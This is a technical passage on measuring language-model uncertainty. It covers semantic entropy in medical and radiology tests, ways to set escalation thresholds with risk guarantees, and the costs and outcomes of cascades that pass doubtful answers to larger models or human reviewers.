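### Tests in medicine

*Measuring large language model uncertainty in women's health*, by Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, reports the largest clinical test. GPT-4o answered 1,670 questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, ten times each. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 (95% interval 0.75–0.78) for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.62 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the answer's tokens were on average under the model. Specialists judged the answers to 105 of the questions, and on those semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 (0.91–1.00).

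Better grading could explain part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.97. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, warn that grading errors can badly distort measures of this kind. Random grading errors pull an AUROC towards 0.5. If a share e of the answers marked right, and the same share of those marked wrong, have the wrong mark, then

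measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC - 0.5) × (1 - 2e).

About 22% of the marks would have to be wrong for a true value of 0.97 to come out as 0.76. That error rate would be high for exam questions with reference answers, so the 105 questions were probably also easier to separate than the rest. It is safer to plan with 0.76.

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, sampled 15 answers from GPT-4o to each of 706 questions about medical images. The model answered 51.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers rejected every question with an entropy above 0.3 (the maximum is about 1.18, because they used base-10 logarithms), 334 questions remained, and the model answered 76.3% of those correctly.

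Most of that gain disappears under a version of the difficulty control. GPT-4o was right on 81.6% of the questions about which type of scan an image showed, but on only 13.6% of those about what was abnormal in it. The filter kept 114 of the 125 scan-type questions and 11 of the 125 abnormality questions. If it had kept the same number of each type but picked them at random, accuracy would have been about 69%, based on the paper's breakdown by question type. So roughly 18 of the 25 percentage points came from dropping the harder types of question, and only 7 from separating right answers from wrong ones within a type.

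A rule that ignored entropy would have done nearly as well as the entropy filter. One dataset had three easier types of question, about the type of scan, the imaging plane and the organ. Answering only those, with one sample each, would have given 74.1% accuracy on 375 questions. The filter did raise accuracy on the abnormality questions, but it kept only 11 of them, of which GPT-4o got four right, so it would be of little use to a clinic that wanted help with abnormalities.

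The comparison should also include signals that take less computation than sampling several answers. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, the probability that GPT-4o gave to its answer on medical licensing exams predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.87, and this takes only one answer per question. Perplexity did worse than answer probability for every model in the study, so its poor results on the obstetrics questions don't rule out other measures based on token probabilities.

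### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so each sample takes a lot of compute. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three mid-sized open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They measured agreement by the majority share and compared it with stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100 that the model gives along with its answer, and with the plain average of the two. The table gives the AUROC for each.

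| Subject | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two samples with both signals did better than eight samples with either one alone. The weighting hardly mattered, as long as both signals counted. Stated confidence also did far better here than hedging, which scored 0.56 in the experiment by Sadi and colleagues. A model's numerical confidence seems to predict errors better than its use of words such as "might", though the two experiments used different models and questions.

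On GSM8K, agreement among eight samples scored 0.707 on average across three models, and only 0.597 for one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Pishehvar and colleagues found a much higher score, 0.871, with a small non-reasoning model, although they measured agreement by entropy instead of the majority share. Del and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running one model, gpt-oss-20b, at high and low reasoning effort with equal token budgets. Agreement was a much weaker signal at high effort. They suggest that during a long chain of thought, a model may already generate and discard alternatives that would otherwise appear as differences between samples.

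Amit and colleagues found a related trade-off in over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their confidence scores worse at separating right from wrong parts of an answer. These scores came from token probabilities and the models' stated confidence, so this is only indirect evidence about disagreement. Even so, a designer who changes the model or its reasoning effort should run the test again.

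### A short test procedure

1. Check the room for improvement. Before drawing repeated samples, get one answer per question from each model and calculate how accurate a perfect router would be, meaning one that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. On GSM8K, it would have reached 57.2%, against 48.4% for always using the larger model. On the synthetic arithmetic, the figures were 67.7% and 65.6%, so even a flawless signal could have gained only about two points. The gap equals the share of questions that the small model gets right and the larger one gets wrong, and in the PopQA pilot it was zero. If cases go to a refusal instead, the room for improvement is the system's own error rate.

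2. Collect enough errors. The questions should come from the system's real work, and the number of errors among them matters more than the total. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.85 and the system is wrong 5% of the time. A test of 250 questions would contain about 12 errors, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.99. With 100 errors, which would take 2,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 0.80 to 0.90. Very small pilots can mislead badly. In a 15-question pilot by Pishehvar and colleagues, a signal based on token probabilities scored 0.857 for the small model's errors, but with 96 questions it scored 0.43, which is worse than chance.

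3. Keep the test questions separate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) offers a workable pattern: 1,000 questions per dataset, with 70% for training, 15% for calibration and 15% for the final test. Plain semantic entropy needs no training, so a designer who uses nothing else can move most of the training share to the test.

4. Grade the answers and check the grading by hand. A specialist should mark a random sample of the answers, including some that the automatic grader marked right. The formula above shows how far a given rate of grading errors would lower the result.

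5. Calculate the AUROC with a confidence interval. The usual method is the bootstrap: draw a new set of the same size from the test questions, allowing repeats, recalculate the AUROC, and do this a couple of thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. This doesn't capture all of the variation from the model's random sampling, so it's worth drawing fresh samples and running the whole test a second time.

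6. Compare the signal with difficulty and with cheap alternatives. Question length, topic and number of steps are all available before any model runs. Token probability and stated confidence need only one answer. If disagreement doesn't beat the best of these by more than the variation between runs, the extra samples aren't worth buying.

7. Compare the results with random escalation. Sending more cases to a better model raises accuracy even if the choice of cases is random. On GSM8K, escalating the 56% of problems with the highest entropy gave an accuracy of 52.8%, while escalating the same number at random gave 43.5%. The difference of about nine points is the signal's own contribution.

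## Setting the threshold for escalation

A disagreement score only ranks cases, so the designer still has to decide how much disagreement should trigger escalation. That decision depends on how serious an error would be, how many resources escalation takes and how many labelled cases are available. The theory for this step comes from selective classification, the study of predictors that may decline to answer.

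### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots the selective risk at each level of coverage as the threshold moves from strict to lax. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits it to El-Yaniv and Wiener's work of 2010. The ten invented cases used earlier to define coverage give these points:

| Most samples allowed outside the largest group | Coverage | Selective risk |
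|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 17% |
| 3 | 70% | 29% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | 33% |
| 7 | 100% | 40% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always, because the self-consistent error in case C survives even the strictest limit.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the curve of a perfect ranking. A model that is right 60% of the time could answer 60% of cases without errors if its score ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. The trigger in the table has a risk of 17% at that coverage, entirely because it ranks some wrong answers above correct ones.

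A designer can choose a point on the curve by capping the risk, requiring a minimum coverage, or assigning penalties to errors and escalations. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* proves that, if the true chance of error in each case is known, all three lead the system to answer when that chance is below a cut-off, and differ only in where the cut-off is. To hit a target exactly, the system may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the cut-off. Many cases tie under a disagreement trigger, because ten samples allow only a few distinct scores.

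### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, a system should escalate when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from escalating. If an error carries a loss of 100 units and a review carries a loss of 8, an answer with probability p of being wrong has an expected loss of 100p, so the system should escalate when p exceeds 8%.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general formula for the threshold, (r - c)/(e - c), where r, c and e are the costs of a rejection, a correct answer and an error. The cost of drawing the samples cancels out because it is added to all three. If sampling adds 2 units to every case, the threshold is (10 - 2)/(102 - 2), which is still 8%.

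The lower the threshold, the more reviews it takes to catch one more error. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) traces this to a result in Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the threshold. At a threshold of 8%, the last cases to be escalated each have an 8% chance of error, so catching one more error takes 12.5 reviews on average, compared with 100 at a threshold of 1%.

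So far the reviewer has been perfect. If the reviewer has a probability q of getting the case wrong, escalating costs 8 + 100q, and the system should escalate only when

p > 0.08 + q.

A reviewer who errs 5% of the time raises the threshold from 8% to 13%. Here q should be the reviewer's error rate on the kind of case being escalated, which may be much higher than their average if the same questions are hard for people and models. With q at 30%, escalation is worthwhile only when the model has more than a 38% chance of being wrong. A shortage of reviewers can raise the threshold further. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) addresses the general problem of deferring to an expert at a cost.

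### Turning a score into a chance of error

Chow's rule requires a probability of error, which entropy doesn't provide. The sotorasib question's score of 0.90 nats doesn't mean that its answer has a 90% chance of being wrong, and an answer with a score of zero could still be wrong. The same score can correspond to very different error rates on different tasks, so the designer has to measure how the error rate varies with entropy on labelled cases.

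Suppose a team has a calibration set of 500 cases. It draws ten samples for each, grades the leading answer and sorts the cases by the number of samples outside the largest group. The figures are invented:

| Samples outside the largest group | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| 1 | 80 | 7 | 9% |
| 2 | 50 | 7 | 14% |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| 4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| 5 or more | 100 | 50 | 50% |

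The last column estimates the chance of error for a new case with the same score. With a perfect reviewer and a threshold of 8%, the system should answer only when all ten samples agree. On these 500 cases, that would cost 3,400 units, from 10 errors and 300 reviews. Answering everything would cost 9,000, and escalating everything 4,000. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, the threshold rises to 13%, so the system should also answer when one sample disagrees. That would cost 4,560 units, compared with 4,900 for answering only the unanimous cases.

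Estimates from small groups are rough. Seven errors in 80 cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 4% to 17%, so we can't tell whether that group's true rate is above or below an 8% threshold. The choice matters little here because, with a perfect reviewer, answering that group as well would raise the cost only from 3,400 to 3,460.

Entropy takes more values than a simple count, which leaves fewer cases at each one. A common solution is to fit a smooth curve through all the data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses logistic calibration, an approach associated with Platt scaling, which maps a score to a probability with an S-shaped curve. For the table above, with s as the number of samples outside the largest group, the curve

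p = 1 / (1 + exp(2.9 - 0.5s))

gives 5%, 8%, 13%, 20% and 29% for s from 0 to 4, close to the observed rates. If the curve fits badly, the rule loses its optimality. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for different classes did better.

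### Choosing a threshold that meets a target

Many organizations can't say how many minutes of a reviewer's time they would spend to prevent harm to one patient, but they may be able to say that no more than 10% of the answers they send out should be wrong. The obvious way to meet this target is to choose the loosest threshold at which the observed risk on the calibration set is 10% or less. In the invented data, the system would then answer whenever four or fewer samples disagree with the leading answer, since 40 of the 400 answers it would send out are wrong.

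That method doesn't allow for chance variation in the calibration set, so a threshold that only just passes there is about as likely as not to have a true risk above the target. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested this with GPT-4 judging which of two texts people would prefer. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, thresholds chosen this way met the target in 47.5% of runs on one task and 54.4% on another.

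Their own method gives a guarantee that holds with a chosen level of confidence. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target risk α and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance that an unlucky calibration set leads to a threshold with a true risk above α. In this example both are 10%.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strict to lax before looking at the calibration results.
3. At the strictest threshold, count the answered cases, n, and the errors among them, k. Then compute an upper bound on the true risk: the largest error rate R at which k or fewer errors in n cases would still have a probability of at least δ. In symbols, the bound is the largest R for which P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ, where Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n independent cases. The bound is exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not a bell-curve approximation.
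4. If the bound is no higher than α, the threshold passes, and the next one gets the same test. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The invented calibration set gives these results:

| Most samples allowed outside the largest group | Answered | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.6% | pass |
| 1 | 280 | 17 | 6.1% | 8.3% | pass |
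| 2 | 330 | 24 | 7.3% | 9.5% | pass |
| 3 | 370 | 32 | 8.6% | 10.8% | fail, stop |
| 4 | 400 | 40 | 10.0% | 12.2% | not tested |

The system answers when at most two samples disagree with the most common answer. Its coverage is 66%, compared with 80% for the obvious method, because it trades coverage for confidence.

The order of testing matters because every extra test is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. One remedy is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With six candidates in the example, that would raise the bound at a limit of 2 to 10.9%, and the system would have to use a limit of 1, with 56% coverage. Testing in a fixed order makes it unnecessary to divide δ. The procedure can end on an unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true risk is above the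 target, only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ, however many thresholds follow it.

The drawback of testing thresholds in a fixed order is that an early failure ends the search. *Learn then Test* (2021) recommends a fixed order when the designer knows in advance which thresholds are most likely to control the risk. The strictest threshold is usually the most likely, but the model must still answer enough cases at that threshold for it to pass. If α and δ are both 10%, a threshold with no errors passes only if the model answered at least 22 cases. If α is 1% and δ is still 10%, the minimum is 230.

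### Results and the cascade

Jung and colleagues applied the method to a cascade of three judges: Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4. Their confidence score, which is related to sample disagreement, comes from simulating five annotators. They prompt a model five times, each time with a different set of examples of human preferences, and average the probabilities it gives to each option. The score is the highest average, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. They also tried semantic entropy over 20 chains of thought from Mistral-7B. It scored well below the simulated annotators on chat responses (an AUROC of 0.572 against 0.632) and slightly below them on summaries (0.650 against 0.654).

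Each judge needs its own threshold, calibrated only on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided. Those cases are harder than average, so a threshold calibrated on all cases would be too lax for them. The method splits δ equally among the judges. The cascade's risk is a weighted average of the judges' risks, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If all three thresholds are safe, the cascade is therefore safe too. Cases that no judge is confident enough to decide remain unanswered.

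The team used 500 calibration cases and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits. They set δ to 10%, so the method should have met its target in at least 90% of runs.

| Task | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the target | Share of decisions made by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |

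On the summaries, the obvious method with GPT-4 alone covered 57.7% of cases, only two points more, and met the target about half as often. Reading the confidence score as a probability did worse on the Chatbot Arena conversations, where GPT-4 answered whenever its confidence was at least 85%. It covered 95.2% of cases but met the target in one run in a thousand.

Most of this success didn't depend on disagreement. With a single simulated annotator, and therefore no disagreement to measure, the cascade still covered 60.9% of the Chatbot Arena cases at the same target. Using five annotators added 2.3 points of coverage and cost more than four times as much. The statistical method works with any score that ranks cases reasonably well, so its results support this way of setting the threshold but provide little evidence about the value of repeated sampling.

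### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods also set thresholds from a calibration set, but their usual guarantee is weaker. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, bound the expected loss, an average over both new cases and possible calibration sets. If the loss is 1 when the system sends out a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, their rule is to take the laxest threshold at which

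(k + 1)/(N + 1) ≤ α,

where N is the size of the whole calibration set. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the new case being an error. With the invented data and a target of 5%, the rule chooses a limit of two dissenting samples, since 25/501 is just under 5%.

A guarantee that holds on average can still fail for many individual calibrations. One of the team's experiments aimed to miss no more than 10% of the polyp pixels in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the 10% limit. A designer who will calibrate once and then run the system for a year would find the guarantee of Jung and colleagues more useful.

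The 5% in the example is also a share of all cases, including the escalated ones, so a system that answers one case in ten and gets half of those wrong would meet it. Selective risk, the error rate among answered cases, is harder to control this way because the proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The share of all cases answered wrongly meets this requirement, but selective risk can rise, as the ten-case table shows.

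Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the theory to selective classification by adding a slack term to the target. The slack is

2 × max(α, 1 - α) × E[K] / (N + 1),

where K is the furthest that the chosen threshold moves, counted in ranked cases, when one case is removed from the data. A good ranking tends to keep K small. If it averages 5 with 500 calibration cases and a 10% target, the slack is 1.8 percentage points. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, point out that the effect on selective risk is the slack divided by the coverage, so a system that answers half its cases could exceed the target by 3.6 points.

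They also construct a case in which an earlier rule, based on the loosest threshold that looks safe, misses its target even though all the data come from the same distribution. They fix this by starting from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and loosening it by only a limited number of cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead restricts the choice to a fixed list of thresholds, which works if the calibration set is large enough for the length of the list.

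### When the guarantee stops holding

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases and that the system handles both the same way. They also cover only the average over the answered cases. Suppose the 330 answers in the worked example include 300 about common drugs, of which 15 are wrong, and 30 about rare drugs, of which nine are wrong. The overall error rate is 7.3%, but the rate for rare drugs is 30%. If rare drugs later make up a third of the answers, the overall rate rises to about 13%, even though the model and threshold have not changed.

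Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested whether a threshold still holds when the mix of questions becomes harder. Using multiple-choice science questions, they set a threshold for a 10% error rate on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then applied it to a mix in which half were hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B and 32% with Llama-3.1-8B. The threshold and the difficulty levels were both based on the same answer-probability score. When a different model's score defined difficulty, the rates were 31% and 36%, so using the same score for both doesn't explain the failures.

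Even when the mix was unchanged, the two models exceeded the limit in 11% and 9% of trials, although the method was supposed to allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but an exact bound already accounts for its size. A more likely cause is that their rule tries 100 thresholds and takes the laxest one that passes, without stopping at the first failure. Chance variation in the test sets, which had only about 586 questions each, probably contributed too.

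Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level eliminated the failures under the shift for both models. The team's full method, which guarantees the error rate for every group at once, also had no failures on the unchanged mix, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The designer must also know which groups to protect, and each group needs enough labelled cases to pass the test on its own.

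Changing the prompt can be as damaging as changing the questions. When Salem and colleagues reused Qwen's threshold with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the answers were wrong. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but it also lowered coverage from 67.4% to 36.0%. A prompt with more formal wording hardly changed the error rate. Since the designer can't tell in advance which changes are harmless, it is safest to recalibrate after any change to the model, the prompt, the temperature or the number of samples.

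Setting a threshold for a new type of question requires new labels. For Llama, 25 labelled science questions were too few to certify any threshold. With 50, the system could answer 27.7% of questions, and with 500 it could answer 70.4%. With a threshold carried over from a harder exam, the system could answer 28.8% of questions for Llama and none for the other two models.

A threshold can still meet its target after some shifts in the data. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on responses from one set of chatbots and tested them on responses from another. At the 85% target, coverage fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but the method still met the target in 91.0% of runs. The shift was mild because the judges stayed the same and the conversations came from the same source. Their proof doesn't cover even this mild shift, so designers can't assume the result holds for others. To check, they would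 need to audit answered cases regularly, as a later section discusses.

Wrong labels can also undermine the calibration, making the threshold too strict or too lax. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Most of the answers were correct, so most of the flips marked correct answers as wrong and made the system more cautious. If a lenient grader marked wrong answers as right, the calibration would instead certify a threshold that is too lax.

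### Why a weak signal stays weak

If the disagreement score were unrelated to error, every threshold in the worked example would have a true risk of 18%, the error rate when the system answers everything. No threshold would be likely to pass a 10% test. The guarantee would still hold, but the system would be useless because it would almost always escalate every case.

Real signals show the same pattern in a milder form. Salem and colleagues compared several scores for Qwen at the same 10% target. The system could answer 84.9% of questions when it used answer probability, but only 5.0% when it used a probe trained to predict correctness. A designer should therefore always check the coverage when judging a guarantee.

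Recalibrating the score doesn't help either. Rabanser and Papernot show that adjustments such as temperature scaling can make confidence values more accurate but rarely change the order of the cases, and the risk-coverage curve depends only on that order. The designer can use a logistic curve to estimate that a case with one dissenting sample has an 8% chance of error, but not to separate the seven wrong answers in that group from the 73 right ones.

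A threshold on disagreement can't separate cases whose samples all agree. In the invented data, 5% of these unanimous answers are wrong, so no threshold can bring the risk below 5%, however many calibration cases the team collects. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* calls this a risk floor. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds on semantic entropy couldn't bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful coverage. When the researchers tuned the threshold to a stricter target without an upper bound, the error rate on new questions stayed well above the target. Combining entropy with a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers lowered the floor, because the probe gave different scores to cases with the same entropy. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the floor may differ in larger ones.

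## Passing the case to another model

A cascade is a chain of models in which a case moves to the next, usually costlier, model when the earlier model's answer is uncertain. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) distinguishes it from pure routing, which picks one model for each question before any model has answered. A cascade runs the small model on every question, including those it escalates, and if it escalates on disagreement, it must sample the small model several times per question. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the samples cost and how often the second model corrects the first.

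### The cost condition

Take the cost of one small-model answer as the unit. Let k be the number of samples per question, r the share of questions that the system escalates, and γ the cost of one large-model answer. Every question costs k units and a share r of them costs γ more, so the average cost is k + rγ. Always using the large model costs γ. The cascade is cheaper if k + rγ < γ, which rearranges to

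γ > k/(1 - r).

To save money with ten samples, the large model must cost more than 11.1 times as much as the small one if the system escalates 10% of questions, and more than 14.3 times as much if it escalates 30%. The required ratio rises steeply as the escalation rate r approaches 1. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) describes this result for coding work, where a system given mostly hard tasks costs about as much as the large model alone, plus the small model's wasted attempts.

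Pishehvar and colleagues derived the condition and found that their own system did not meet it. They took γ to be about 12 because their larger model has about 12 times as many parameters as the smaller one. The system was most accurate on GSM8K when it escalated 56% of the problems, but it then used 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units of compute per problem, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Escalating less often would not have fixed this. With ten samples and a γ of 12, the cascade uses less compute than the large model only if it escalates fewer than one problem in six, and at about that rate it answered 42.4% of the problems correctly, compared with 48.4% for the large model.

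Drawing fewer samples solved the problem, because five samples detected the small model's errors as well as ten did (see the section on measuring disagreement). The table compares several settings, some of which combine entropy with the probabilities the small model gave to its own tokens.

| Samples | Signal | Escalated | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (large model alone) | – | – | 48.4% | 12.0 |
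| 3 | Entropy and token probability | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | Entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Entropy and token probability | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 10 | Entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |

With entropy alone, five samples saved only 3%. The combined signal saved 18%. The team chose these settings on the same 250 problems it used to measure the savings, so the savings would probably be a little smaller on new problems. Using fewer samples also makes the small model's answers less accurate, because the system returns the majority answer. Without escalation, the small model's accuracy was 39.2% with ten samples, 36.4% with five and 31.2% with three.

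The condition shows whether a cascade is cheaper, but not whether it is worth using. The ten-sample system cost 4.7 units more per problem than the large model alone and was 4.4 percentage points more accurate, so each error it avoided cost as much as about 107 small-model answers. That could be worthwhile for a medical question but not for a film recommendation.

Parameter counts are only a rough guide to cost, and real prices can be kinder to a cascade. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.50 per million output tokens, Sonnet 5.5 at $10, Opus 5.5 at $20 and Fable 5.2 at $40. Input prices are in the same proportions. If all the models write answers of equal length, a cascade that starts with Haiku is cheaper than always using the second model up to an escalation rate of 1 - k/γ:

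| Second model | γ | Highest escalation rate, 5 samples | Highest escalation rate, 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 75% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5 | 40 | 88% | 75% |
| Fable 5.2 | 80 | 94% | 88% |

Between Sonnet and Opus, γ is only 2, so a trigger that drew even two samples from Sonnet could never be cheaper than always using Opus. Haiku also costs five times as much when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, which cuts every γ in the table to a fifth. For long prompts below that limit, caching makes repeated sampling cheaper. Storing the prompt on the first request costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reusing it on each later request costs a tenth of the normal price, so ten samples can cost about 2.15 times as much in input as one, instead of ten times. Reasoning models can write very different amounts before they answer, so a designer should compare the cost per answer,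 not the price per token.

Some cascades avoid repeated sampling. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a probe on the small model's hidden states to predict, before the model answers, whether it will fail. One such cascade matched the stronger model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost. Pishehvar and colleagues tried looking up similar questions that both of their models had already answered. That lowered the cost on GSM8K to 6.8 units, but the AUROC for detecting the small model's errors fell from 0.872 to 0.607. Building the collection of 150 past questions cost 3,300 units, which the savings over always using the large model would offset after about 635 new questions.

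Escalation can also save a lot of money even when the signal that triggers it is weak. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small models scored educational assessments and passed decisions to a larger model from the same family when their stated confidence was low. This cut costs by 76% for Claude, 49% for GPT and 81% for Gemini. The Gemini cascade saved the most, but its scoring was clearly worse than the larger model's because the small Gemini model's confidence predicted its errors poorly.

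### Asking several small models instead of one

The answers that a trigger compares can come from different models. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025), small models, typically three, each answer the question once by greedy decoding. Software measures how similar each answer is to the others, and the answer with the highest average similarity becomes the candidate. The system returns the candidate if that similarity is high enough and escalates otherwise. The method needs no training and uses only the models' text output.

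Soiffer and colleagues escalated to Llama 3.1 70B and measured quality with the whole cascade limited to 40% of the computation needed to run that model on every case. They compared their method with cascades that used one small model's token probabilities. The BLEURT and ROUGE-L scores in the table measure how closely a text matches a reference.

| Task | Agreement among models | Token probability | 70B model alone |
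|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (accuracy) | 84.3% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| French-to-English translation (BLEURT) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.747 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| Trivia (accuracy) | 75.0% | 77.6% | 80.7% |

The agreement-based cascade also saved time. On reading comprehension, it reached 98% of the large model's accuracy in 163 milliseconds per question, compared with 410 for the large model. On trivia, the time saving was only 14%. These times assume the small models run in parallel on separate hardware. Much of the advantage could disappear if they have to run one after another.

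The compute used by the small models helps explain the poor result on trivia. By parameter count, the three small models used for reading comprehension add up to about 14% of the 70B model, so a 40% budget leaves room to escalate roughly a quarter of the questions. The three used for trivia were larger and add up to 27%, which leaves room for only about 13%. The token-probability cascade ran a single 8B model, so it could escalate more than twice as many. Soiffer and colleagues also compared the two cascades at equal escalation rates, ignoring compute, and found almost the same average accuracy (77.2% and 77.4%).

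On trivia, three models of about 1 billion parameters did worse than a single 3-billion-parameter model using token probabilities, even with cost ignored. The three averaged 50.4% across escalation rates, and the single model averaged 60.2%. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that when answers are only a few tokens long and most models don't know them, the models disagree so often that disagreement is little help in choosing which questions to escalate. When the system doesn't escalate, it must also choose among differing answers, and always picking the best of the three would have closed about half of the initial accuracy gap.

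### Corrected, wasted and spoiled answers

In all these systems, the second model answers the question from scratch, and its answer replaces the first one. This improves accuracy only if the first answer was wrong and the second is right. If both are right or both are wrong, the extra computation is wasted, and if the first was right and the second is wrong, the replacement introduces an error.

Pishehvar and colleagues call this last outcome harmful escalation. They call an escalation wasted whenever the small model was already right, whatever the large model does. When their ten-sample system escalated 56% of the GSM8K problems, 13.5% of the escalations were wasted, including the 4.3% that were harmful. These rates and the models' overall accuracy are enough to work out what happened to all 250 problems, and what escalation would have done to those the system kept:

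| Small model | Large model | Escalated | Not escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 45 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 6 | 16 |
| Right | Right | 13 | 58 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 76 | 31 |
| Total | | 140 | 110 |

The cascade corrected 45 of the 50 errors that the large model could fix. By not escalating the other 110 problems, it missed five corrections but avoided 16 cases where the large model would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. It therefore got 132 problems right, compared with 121 for the large model alone. Escalating more would have lost this advantage. At an escalation rate of 89%, 8.5% of escalations were harmful and accuracy fell to 49.6%.

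More than half of the escalated problems ended with a wrong answer from both models. The definition of waste leaves these out, but they were the largest expense. Including these, 82 of the large model's 140 answers, or 59%, were wrong. A system that treats the second model's answer as final will therefore return many wrong answers on the cases it flagged as doubtful. The second model needs its own threshold, as each judge has in the cascade of Jung and colleagues, and a way to pass on or decline cases it can't settle.

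### Predicting whether the second model will help

Disagreement among the small model's samples indicates that it is probably wrong, but the expected gain from escalating is the chance that the second model will correct an error minus the chance that it will spoil a correct answer. A correction adds one right answer, a spoiled answer removes one, and other outcomes leave the total unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Signed Rescue Routing* that a system limited to a fixed number of escalations should choose the cases with the largest expected gain. If it had selected a case with a smaller expected gain than one it left out, swapping the two would raise its expected accuracy.

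The difference also equals the first model's chance of error minus the second model's, since the cases where both are wrong cancel out. The rule is therefore the same as the one for an imperfect reviewer in the section on thresholds, which is to escalate when p - q exceeds the cost of a review relative to the cost of an error.

To apply the rule, a designer runs both models on the calibration set and counts corrections and spoiled answers at each level of disagreement. Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict these outcomes from the small model's answer probabilities. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice questions, the larger model would have corrected 12.4% of the answers and spoiled 5.3%. Their results for the trained classifiers contradict these figures. They report that when the system escalated half of the questions, 55% of the escalations were corrections.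 That would be 27.5% of all questions, more than twice as many as the larger model could correct. The proof doesn't depend on those results, but the size of the practical benefit is unclear.

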